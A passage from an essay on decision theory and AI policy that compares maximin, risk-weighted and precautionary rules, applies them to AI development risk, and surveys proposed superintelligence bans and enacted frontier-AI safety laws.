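With risk included and the same halving of weights, fast development beats restraint until the probability of lasting loss of control reaches about 26 percent, which is between the thresholds of 10 and 53 percent under the two rules based on averages. For painless extinction, the threshold is about 71 percent. The threshold is lower for loss of control because the people it harms rank among the worst off, who get the most weight, whereas extinction only removes well-off people, who get the least.

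Anyone who considers extinction uniquely terrible will think this gives it too little weight. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that, if everyone's welfare is equal, their rule depends only on the expected number of people, so it ranks 10 billion people for certain the same as an even chance of 20 billion or nobody. They also admit that the rule can make planners change their minds. A person's weight depends partly on how people would have fared in futures that did not happen, so a plan that looked best at the start may no longer look best once some of those futures have been ruled out.

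### When policy changes the risk

*Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, a climate economics paper by Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), studies a choice closer to the one about AI, in which policy affects whether later generations exist. It compares three paths for emissions: continuing past trends, limiting warming to 3 °C, and limiting it to 2 °C. Cutting emissions costs people money now but lowers the chance of extinction.

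Their model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, a figure taken from the British government's Stern Review of climate economics. That gives humanity a 90 percent chance of surviving a century. Warming above 1 °C adds to the yearly risk. If each extra degree adds 1 in 1,000, a century at 2 °C lowers the chance of survival to 82 percent. If it adds 1 in 100, the chance is 33 percent.

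The researchers then varied two ethical settings. One is inequality aversion, which sets how much more a gain matters when it goes to someone poorer. At very high values, it gives nearly absolute priority to the worst off. The other is the weight on population size, which runs from 0, where only average welfare matters, to 1, where total welfare matters. The table shows the best policy if each degree adds only one in a million to the yearly risk.

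| Weight on population size | Low inequality aversion (0.5 to 1) | Medium (1.5 to 2.5) | High (3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average welfare) | 2 °C | 3 °C | Past trends continue |
| 0.1 | 2 °C | 3 °C | 2 °C |
| 1 (total welfare) | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |

In the top row, a planner more concerned for the worst off chooses less climate policy. Economic growth makes later generations richer, so the present generation is the poorest and the planner doesn't want it to pay. Survival into a rich future adds little, because highly inequality-averse planners place little value on extra wealth. Yet at high inequality aversion, a population weight of just 0.1 is enough to switch the planner from no policy to the strictest one.

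Méjean, Pottier and colleagues explain the switch in *When opposites attract*. If humanity dies out early, the people who will ever have lived are few and relatively poor. A planner strongly averse to inequality finds that outcome especially bad once the planner gives some weight to how many people ever live. This second study compared 250 limits on total carbon emissions. For one intermediate pair of ethical settings, the best limit was 4,600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if warming had no effect on extinction. It fell to 2,800 billion tonnes if each degree of warming added one in ten million to the yearly risk of extinction.

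This is a very large change in policy for a tiny change in risk. Even at a sustained warming of 10 °C, an added yearly extinction risk of one in ten million per degree lowers the chance of surviving a century only from 90.479 to 90.471 percent. The policy changes so much because the planner doesn't discount later generations merely for being later, and a small yearly risk adds up over a very long time. In the first study, Méjean and colleagues had to run the calculation for 10,000 years, because stopping sooner could make continued emissions look best by leaving out later benefits of survival. A reader who distrusts forecasts over 10,000 years has reason to distrust the exact carbon limits too. The researchers call their extinction figures illustrative, and the model omits disasters that kill only part of humanity.

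Those numbers don't apply to AI, but another of the model's results probably does. If each degree of warming adds one in ten to the yearly risk, the best policy is to relax the limit on emissions, because later generations are then so unlikely to exist that the planner might as well let the present one consume more. Méjean and colleagues call this a doom effect. A government might reason similarly about AI if it believed that rival countries would build uncontrollable systems whatever it did. Restraint would then leave its citizens worse off and save almost nobody. The case for restraint therefore holds only if the risk is serious and policy can still reduce it.

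### Whether caution could favour extinction

So far, the worst life in the AI example has been at 5, slightly better than neutral. Some possible futures are worse. If lasting loss of control left the third generation at −40, in lives of unrelieved suffering, extinction would no longer be the worst outcome, even if absent generations are counted as zero.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew turns this thought into an argument. Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities are to give humanity a long future and to make it a good one. Pettigrew imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. There are four possible futures, and their value is measured in years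 of extremely happy life.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The long futures last a billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time. Either donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities rise or fall in proportion.

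Expected value strongly favours the Happy Future Fund. The long happy future adds 10¹⁴ to the total and the miserable one subtracts 10¹², so making both slightly more likely raises expected value by the equivalent of about a billion years of extremely happy life. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

Pettigrew then replaces expected value with Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which shrinks the chance of each gain before adding up the gains. Raising chances to the power of 1.5 reduces the weight of the happy future from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, so it contributes only 3.2 × 10¹¹. The weight of the miserable future rises by half, so it now subtracts 1.5 × 10¹², almost five times as much. Reducing the risk of extinction makes both futures more likely, so it now does more harm than good. The Quiet End Foundation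 comes out best and the Happy Future Fund worst.

This doesn't take extreme caution. Someone with the same attitude would accept seeing 35 new birds for certain in place of an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Buchak used a power of 2.5 in her climate example.

Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to people who are not cautious themselves. Suppose the leader of a roped party of eight climbers must decide alone whether to continue, and knows that five would accept the danger and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because risk-averse people who might suffer serious harm have a special claim. Most people are somewhat risk-averse, so a donor who chooses on behalf of humanity should be as well. Buchak would assume the most cautious reasonable attitude whenever the affected person's attitude is unknown. Pettigrew finds that too strong, and would give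 cautious attitudes extra weight but not a veto. For example, a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think the dangers outweigh the benefits.

One reply is that the happy future is worth more than its pleasures if it also contains great art and science, and nothing in the miserable future is correspondingly bad. Pettigrew calculates that multiplying the happy future's value by 2.5 is enough to reverse the result for a power of 1.5, but multiplying it by 8 is not enough for a power of 1.6. Another reply is that donors can try to make the future better as well as longer. A relatively small improvement is enough at 1.5, but a more risk-averse donor would need a much larger one.

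The probability of the miserable future is a weaker point in the argument. If the donor raises the chances to the power of 1.5 and Pettigrew's other figures stay the same, the Happy Future Fund wins when that probability is below about 1 in 24 million, instead of 1 in 10 million. If the donor squares the chances, the threshold is about 1 in 100 million. Nobody can estimate the probability of events spread over a billion years precisely enough to distinguish these numbers. The calculation therefore shows that ordinary caution could favour extinction, but it gives no good grounds for thinking that it does.

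A supporter of maximin can't use this reply, because maximin ignores how likely each outcome is. If every policy that keeps humanity alive might end in lasting misery, and painless extinction is available for certain, maximin favors extinction whether the chance of misery is one in ten or one in a trillion. This applies even to a policy of restraint, since a world without advanced AI could also fall under a permanent tyranny. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic blocks the conclusion if the chance of lasting misery is negligible. If the chance is not negligible, the supporter has to appeal to something other than the worst-off generation's welfare, such as Rawls's duty to pass on just institutions or people's right not to have others decide that humanity should end.

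Pettigrew expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a refutation of the longtermist's ethics, but does not say whether they should. Even someone who accepted the conclusion would have little reason to welcome reckless AI development. The Quiet End Foundation offers a peaceful end, while an AI that kills the living leaves them at 20 in the table. Fast development could also bring about the long miserable future, if AI systems that nobody can correct kept people alive in terrible conditions. A risk-averse person who feared that outcome most would compare how likely it is under fast development and under restraint, and would probably choose restraint.

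## How precautionary principles work and what they would ask of AI developers

People who want to restrain AI often appeal to a precautionary principle instead of maximin. They then don't have to rank generations or work out the worst outcome of every option. They only need to identify a serious threat, give some evidence that it is real and propose a response. But they still have to decide how serious the threat must be, how much evidence is enough and which response to choose, so two people who both endorse "the precautionary principle" can disagree about almost every policy.

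### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The philosophers Per Sandin, in 1999, and Neil Manson, in 2002, showed that precautionary principles share a structure. A harm threshold sets how bad the threatened outcome must be, and a knowledge threshold sets how good the evidence must be that the activity could cause it. If a threat passes both, the principle calls for a remedy, which can range from a warning label to a ban. Sandin also counted a fourth element, whether the remedy is compulsory or merely allowed. The economist Alan Randall later turned this structure into a template, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes: when evidence stronger than E points to a threat worse than T, respond with a remedy more potent than R.

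Suppose testers find that a new AI model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus in 3 out of 100 attempts. A moderate rule might require a developer to fix the fault before release if tests give some evidence that the model could help someone kill thousands of people. The developer would then have to delay the release. The table changes one part of the rule at a time.

| Change to the rule | What happens to the model |
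|---|---|
| Harm threshold rises to human extinction | The company can release it, unless there is evidence that such a virus could kill everyone |
| Knowledge threshold falls to bare possibility | The company must delay, and so must the makers of almost every other capable model |
| Knowledge threshold rises to proof | The company can release it until somebody proves the danger, perhaps after an epidemic |
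| Remedy weakens to disclosure | The company can release it at once, along with the test results |
| Remedy strengthens to a ban | The company can never release it, even if it fixes the fault |

Lowering the knowledge threshold broadens the rule most, because anyone can describe a possible disaster. The remedy also has to suit the thresholds. A low harm threshold is tolerable if the remedy is a published report, but a ban on everything that might kill fifty people would shut down much of industry.

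### Weak and strong forms

The best-known weak form comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. It does not specify which measures to take, and a government that refused to act because the measures cost too much would not be violating it.

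Even Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a rule like this, because the policies they favour are cost-effective by anyone's standard.

The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, not on the public. On a strict reading, proponents must show that an activity is safe before they start it.

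How much a duty to show safety demands of developers depends on the standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that proponents of an activity would have to prove its safety with absolute certainty. They have to prove it to some agreed standard, as drug companies already do before they can sell a new medicine. Placing the burden of proof on developers also gives them a reason to run tests, which they might prefer to avoid if they were free to carry on until somebody else proved harm. Some writers would share the burden, requiring people who want regulation to produce some evidence of a threat before developers have to supply information about safety.

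Neither form is equivalent to maximin. The weak form does not rank options. The strict reading of the strong form tests one activity for safety, whereas maximin compares the worst outcomes of all the options, including doing nothing. Suppose an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction is heading for Earth. Engineers have a rocket that is certain to break it up, but the fragments might kill millions. Nobody can show the launch is safe, so the strict reading forbids it. Maximin favours the launch, because its worst outcome is millions of deaths, while doing nothing leads to extinction.

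### Versions that count the cost

Sunstein rejects maximin as a general rule for regulators but proposes a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle for extreme cases. The principle, which he set out in 2007 mainly with climate change in mind, supports special measures against catastrophic risks even when regulators cannot estimate their probability reliably.

The most modest version of the precautionary principle only requires regulators to take the expected value of a catastrophe seriously, however unlikely it is. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, but people often treat such a small chance as if it were zero. Politicians also have a reason to neglect it, because the costs of prevention come immediately and the benefits may come long after they leave office. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, as people do when they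 buy insurance. A still stronger version eliminates the worst case outright, which Sunstein would do only in the special circumstances he lists for maximin.

A homeowner who pays $1,200 a year to insure against an expected loss of $800 is buying a margin of this kind. Someone who followed maximin would pay almost any premium below the value of the house, however small the chance of a fire.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel keeps the three adjustable parts, which he calls a "tripod", and adds rules for setting them. He uses the weak form to test decision rules, and says regulators should avoid any that scientific uncertainty would paralyse. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate to the threat, and defines proportionality as consistency and efficiency.

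To be consistent, a version of the precautionary principle must not forbid the precaution it is used to justify. The version "forbid any policy that could possibly lead to extinction" rules out fast AI development, but it cannot justify a ban, because it rules that out too: a pandemic might arrive that only advanced AI could have stopped. A version that requires more evidence might be "forbid any policy if scientific evidence supports a specific account of how it could lead to extinction". If the evidence about AI meets that standard and the evidence about the pandemic does not, this version can consistently justify a ban.

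Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. In Steel's procedure, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, regulators begin with a safety target and then choose the least stringent knowledge threshold that gives consistent advice. If licensing developers and banning them would both meet the target, regulators should choose licensing. Maximin would require the ban, whatever its cost, if its worst outcome were even slightly better.

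No policy can reduce the chance of extinction to zero, so a target for AI would probably have to specify what chance is acceptable. Regulators would then need to estimate the chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such estimates.

### Risks of total ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues reserve precaution for "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. For local and recoverable harms, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If an activity might cause ruin, they would forbid it unless its proponents can show with near-certainty that it is safe. Unlike Gardiner's core principle, this rule applies even when people know the probabilities.

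They illustrate the difference with two technologies. They think nuclear accidents do comparatively limited and well-understood damage, so nuclear power does not need the same precaution. They think genetically modified crops could do worldwide harm, and they want severe limits on them.

One of their arguments concerns repetition. If someone runs an independent risk of ruin with probability p again and again, the chance of ruin after n attempts is

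1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of being ruined is about 1 percent after 100 attempts, 63 percent after 10,000 and more than 99 percent after 50,000. Each risk looks reasonable on its own, but accepting every such risk almost certainly ends in ruin. Earlier gains don't help, because ruin wipes them out too.

The argument also applies to a series of increasingly capable AI models. If companies released ten a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the total risk would reach nearly 10 percent within a decade. But the risk from each release may change. If researchers learned enough from each model to halve the danger of the next, the total risk would stay below 1 in 500 however many models followed. The risk from each release could also grow, since later models will be able to do more. So the argument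 from repetition is a strong reason to care whether safety research keeps up with capabilities, but it doesn't show that every small risk of ruin is intolerable.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts for ever, so the loss is infinite. Even a tiny probability of an infinite loss then outweighs any finite gain. But by this calculation a 1 in 2 chance of extinction is no worse than a 1 in a billion chance, because both have an infinite expected loss. Taleb and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations that life has survived for three billion years. It is also doubtful that the loss is infinite. Humanity would presumably not have lasted for ever anyway, so extinction would take away an enormous but finite amount of future life. People can weigh a finite loss against gains, even if the loss is usually greater.

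The practical advice doesn't depend on treating ruin as infinitely bad, and it differs from maximin. Taleb and colleagues advise people to change their options until none can lead to ruin, then manage the remaining risks in the ordinary way. The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a similar rule in 2003, which rejects every option with any chance of an outcome below some floor and uses another rule to choose among the rest. In the invented table of AI policies, a floor of 10 removes only fast development. If we then choose by expected value, slow development is better than the ban unless the chance of uncontrollable AI is above about 55 percent, whereas maximin selects the ban whatever the chance.

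### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

The strictest AI proposals are strong precautionary principles applied to a narrow target. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls on governments to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Its supporters included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

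Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that the institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Under the prohibition, anyone who wanted to build such a system would have to wait until scientists agreed that it was safe, even if nobody had shown that the project was dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is fair in principle, because the prohibition has conditions for ending it, but they may be hard to meet in practice. AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ so much that a consensus could be decades away.

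Public buy-in is a matter of consent rather than evidence, so the public could refuse a system even if scientists agreed it was safe. Buchak's carpool driver has to ask the passengers before taking them out with broken seatbelts, and the same reasoning could support asking the public about superintelligence. But the statement does not specify how to measure consent. The institute's own poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety, which leaves open what result would be enough to lift the prohibition.

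In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, and they urge a global ban. The book's website illustrates such a ban with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed version, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

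Their harm threshold is extremely high, since they define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But their knowledge threshold for any single project is close to zero. If developers exceed the agreement's limits without permission, the coalition is to assume that they are trying to build superintelligence. The limits apply to the number of calculations used in training, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

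- Above 10²⁴ operations, the agreement prohibits training, apart from exceptions that the coalition can make for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must disclose their code and data, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Either country's inspectors can refuse.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

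DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would have prohibited training it. The agreement would let people keep using models that already exist.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, though they concede that this is normally a bad idea. They estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today, and the limit would no longer prevent dangerous models from being trained.

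The agreement would last until AI development stopped being catastrophically dangerous. The conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. Either the United States or China could veto a permanent relaxation of the limits.

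Other treaty proposals change the remedy as the amount of computation rises. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes plans under which only a joint international laboratory could develop models using more than a set amount of computation, 10²³ operations in one plan and 10²⁴ in another. That would stop companies and countries from racing each other, but the laboratory could still make a fatal mistake.

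Of the two American proposals from autumn 2026, Amodei's would only slow advanced AI. The bill from Sanders and Casar is stricter. It combines a ban with a pause, but the pause might be short because a federal agency can write rules much sooner than scientists can reach a consensus.

### What enacted laws require

Enacted laws are much milder. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its disclosure and whistleblower rules also begin in January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish safety frameworks or undergo audits until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The firm considers the three laws similar enough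 to amount to a national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's text of the Californian law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition.

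This harm threshold is far below extinction, and the requirements are correspondingly light. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But each company writes its own framework, and in California it can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. A company could find that its model posed a catastrophic risk, publish a summary of the finding and release the model anyway, if its framework allowed that.

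Illinois adds an annual audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The comparison also suggests a weakness, since investors who dislike what a company discloses can sell their shares, but the public has no similar way to avoid an epidemic that AI helped cause.

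The European Union's AI Act requires more. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. Systemic risks include large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, and in serious cases it can have a model withdrawn. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so it may discover a problem only afterwards.

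| Measure | Harm it addresses | What triggers it | Who must show what | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Harms up to extinction | Developing superintelligence | Those who want to build it need a scientific consensus on safety | Consensus and public buy-in |
| Agreement by Scher and colleagues | Destruction of humanity | Training above 10²² operations, with prohibition above 10²⁴ | Developers must satisfy inspectors before training | Proven alignment methods and other safeguards |
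| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Developers must assess and reduce risks, without prior approval | No end date, but developers can contest the classification |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In California, over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | In California, training above 10²⁶ operations | Developers must disclose their plans, but need not prove safety | No end date |
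| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same, plus an independent audit of compliance | No end date, but developers can follow equivalent federal rules instead |

The proposed agreement would prohibit training runs one-hundredth the size of the smallest that California's law covers. A bill that Tokson supported would have brought California somewhat closer to the strong form by barring developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

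The enacted laws are still precautionary in the weak sense. Their duties apply from a set amount of computation, before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. Much of what the state laws require is information, and Randall thinks a good remedy should produce evidence as well as protect people. Legislators could learn from incident reports that they need stricter rules. Taleb and colleagues would reply that evidence of ruin comes too late to be useful, and they would be right about any catastrophe that happens without smaller accidents first.

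Under maximin, the enacted laws do not improve the case for fast development unless they rule out the worst outcome. A company could obey all the state laws and still build a system that nobody could control, so the worst outcome of fast development would stay at 0 in the invented table. If the laws cut the chance of uncontrollable AI from 10 percent to 5, the expected value of fast development would rise from 81 to 85.5, but its ranking under maximin would not change.

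Even the proposed ban might not satisfy maximin. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a secret project could build superintelligence despite the agreement, so extinction would remain possible. Their argument relies on probability rather than maximin. They call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely, with far fewer lives at stake. By that standard, even the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12 percent would justify strict measures, though not necessarily a decades-long ban.

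## The objection that these rules forbid all risky progress

Nearly everything people do carries some risk of disaster, and so does inaction. Critics have long argued that maximin and precautionary principles therefore forbid far too much. If a slight chance of catastrophe is enough to rule out AI, it should also rule out vaccines, electricity and perhaps even a ban on AI. If these critics are right, the argument for restraint fails, because it assumes that the case against fast development does not apply equally to the alternatives.

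### Risks on every side

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Under the principle he describes, regulators must act on any possible risk to the environment or to people's health and safety, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He allows that the risk must meet a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, so one person's unfounded warning is not enough to trigger regulation.

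Regulation can create risks by taking away benefits. Slow approval of new drugs protects patients from bad medicines but also keeps them from getting good ones. Regulation can also replace one danger with another, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. And it costs money. Because poorer people tend to be less healthy, a rule that lowers incomes may shorten lives. When Sunstein was writing, estimates of the amount of regulatory spending that leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million.

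His examples include a dispute over arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, a limit of 50 parts per billion might result in more than 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. If every $7 million spent leads to one death, that spending could cause nearly 30. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would drive people to highly contaminated private wells. The strong principle therefore rules out both limits.

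A ban on advanced AI would fail the same test, because nobody can show that it wouldn't delay cures, push research into secret military projects or leave people poorer.

This is a good objection to the principle Sunstein describes, but it is less clear who holds that principle. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* calls it a hypothetical version that demands precaution regardless of cost or the likelihood of harm. A strict reading of the Wingspread statement comes close, but most supporters of precaution want something milder.

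The objection also does not apply to maximin, which compares options instead of testing each one separately. However dangerous the options are, maximin permits at least one of them, because at least one has a worst outcome no worse than the others'. Ignoring the wells, someone who applied maximin to the arsenic figures would compare 100 deaths with 30 and choose the tighter limit. Sunstein agrees that maximin differs from the precautionary principle, since people invoke the principle even when they know the probabilities. He thinks anyone who means maximin should defend it directly.

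Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, suggests that the strong principle seems helpful only because people consider just some of the risks. They notice what a new technology might do to them, overlook what they would lose without it, and often assume that nature is benign. He recommends looking at all the risks together. Maximin requires this too, since a chooser has to find the worst outcome of every option. But anyone who considers all the risks will find catastrophes that have nothing to do with AI.

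### When every option could end in catastrophe

In the earlier example of a pandemic that might kill everyone, if AI makes no difference to the pandemic, maximin ranks the three AI policies equally, and only leximin's tie-break restores the ban. Leximin seems to treat the pandemic correctly, because a disaster that strikes equally under every policy should not affect the choice between them. Maskin's condition about ignoring states in which all the options do equally well expresses the same idea, and leximin satisfies it while maximin does not.

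If more advanced AI would make the pandemic less severe, maximin favours slow development over a ban, even if the pandemic has a one in a billion chance of happening and uncontrollable AI has a one in three chance. Maximin's disregard for probability, which supported a ban even if an AI disaster was unlikely, counts against a ban in this case.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) takes this kind of reasoning to its extreme by pointing out that nobody can ever rule out extinction. A change in the state of empty space might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, and it could reach and destroy the Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore a possible outcome of everything people do, so maximin favours whichever action is best if extinction is imminent. Bostrom concludes that people who follow the rule should start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

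Leximin doesn't solve this problem, even though the disaster can occur under every policy. It compares second-worst outcomes only when the worst ones tie exactly, and they may not tie, because policies can differ in how much people enjoy the time before the end. Suppose the three AI policies each score 4 if the world ends next year, because people spend much of that year working and saving. A fourth policy, in which everyone stops work and uses up what they have, scores 5 if the world ends and 10 if it doesn't. Maximin and leximin both rank the fourth policy first, because its worst outcome is 5 and no AI policy has a worst outcome above 4. That one-point advantage depends on the world ending next year, which will almost certainly not happen.

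Bostrom instead proposes maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster, a rule of thumb he calls maxipok. Under this rule, a cosmic accident that no policy can influence does not affect the choice. But maxipok relies on probabilities, which maximin ignores, so it replaces maximin rather than repairing it.

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic answers the objection more directly, because people can reasonably exclude a collapse of empty space from the decision table. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are harder to exclude, so they stay in the table, and the choice between slow development and a ban then depends on whether AI would increase or reduce those risks.

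### Too many dangers to pay for

Sunstein also argues against maximin by imagining a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards whose probabilities it cannot estimate. It faces an equal number of hazards that would be bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, and it knows that some of these have a 90 percent chance of happening. Removing any one hazard is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it spends its money on the possible catastrophes and may have nothing left to prevent harms that are very likely.

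Sunstein's complaint about maximin is accurate only if the society can afford to remove every catastrophic hazard. Suppose it can afford to remove ten hazards. If exactly ten are catastrophic, maximin requires it to remove those ten. If twenty are catastrophic, at least ten remain whatever the society does. The worst possible outcome is then the same in every case, so maximin gives no reason to prefer removing ten catastrophic hazards to removing ten likely ones, or to removing none.

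Leximin does give the society a reason to remove each catastrophic hazard, because each removal leaves one fewer terrible outcome on the list. A society that followed leximin would therefore spend its whole budget on preventing possible catastrophes. The tie-break that restored the ban in the pandemic example makes this problem worse.

Rawls would answer that such a society cares a great deal about what it gives up, so it should not use maximin. Requiring threats to be realistic also shortens the list. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and uncontrollable AI might all be on it, but it is hard to think of a thousand such threats. Even so, four expensive precautions could leave too little money to treat common diseases.

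Restraint on AI also differs from the precautions in Sunstein's example because most of its cost falls outside public budgets. Safety tests take developers' money and time. A ban gives up income and discoveries that could have helped protect people from other dangers, so Sunstein's example is a stronger objection to a ban than to tests.

### Peterson's impossibility theorem

Peterson, who had earlier proposed rejecting options that might fall below some floor, came to think that precautionary principles cannot work as rules for action at all. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. "Fatal" here means bad enough to call for precaution. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions that Peterson proved inconsistent in the more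 powerful of two theorems. In plain words, they are:

1. If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, prefer the one less likely to do so, provided that the risks are not negligible and the difference between them is large enough.
2. If a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for the change.
3. Never prefer one option to another that does at least as well in every state.
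4. Rank all the options, without going in circles.

The conflict is mainly between precaution and trade-offs. Suppose a government switches to an AI policy that lowers the chance of extinction but also lowers the chance of an excellent outcome. If trade-offs are possible, some switch of this kind leaves the new policy exactly as good as the old one. But if the chance of extinction falls enough to matter, precaution requires the government to prefer the new policy.

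Boyer-Kassem replies that the trade-off condition assumes what supporters of precaution deny. They think fatal outcomes are so bad that ordinary benefits cannot make up for them, so adding the opposite assumption naturally produces a contradiction. They can reject the condition and remain consistent.

Boyer-Kassem also thinks Peterson misstates the idea of precaution by comparing only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a repair team has two ways to fix a leaking nuclear plant. To use invented numbers, suppose the first method kills the team in one situation, which has a 10 percent chance, and the second kills them in any of ten other situations, each with a 3 percent chance. Peterson's condition favours the second method because 3 percent is less than 10 percent, although that method is three times as likely to kill the team. If we describe the ten situations as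 a single one with a 30 percent chance, the condition favours the first method instead. No sensible supporter of precaution wants a rule that depends on how the possibilities are divided up.

His remaining objection is that the theorem needs a list of possible outcomes, and regulators often don't have one. Nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome when companies began making chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that caused it.

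Peterson answered these objections, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. His point about trade-offs defeats the charge of incoherence, but someone who accepts no trade-offs must turn down any benefit, however large, that comes with a significant increase in the risk of catastrophe. That is close to the extreme rule that critics originally complained about.

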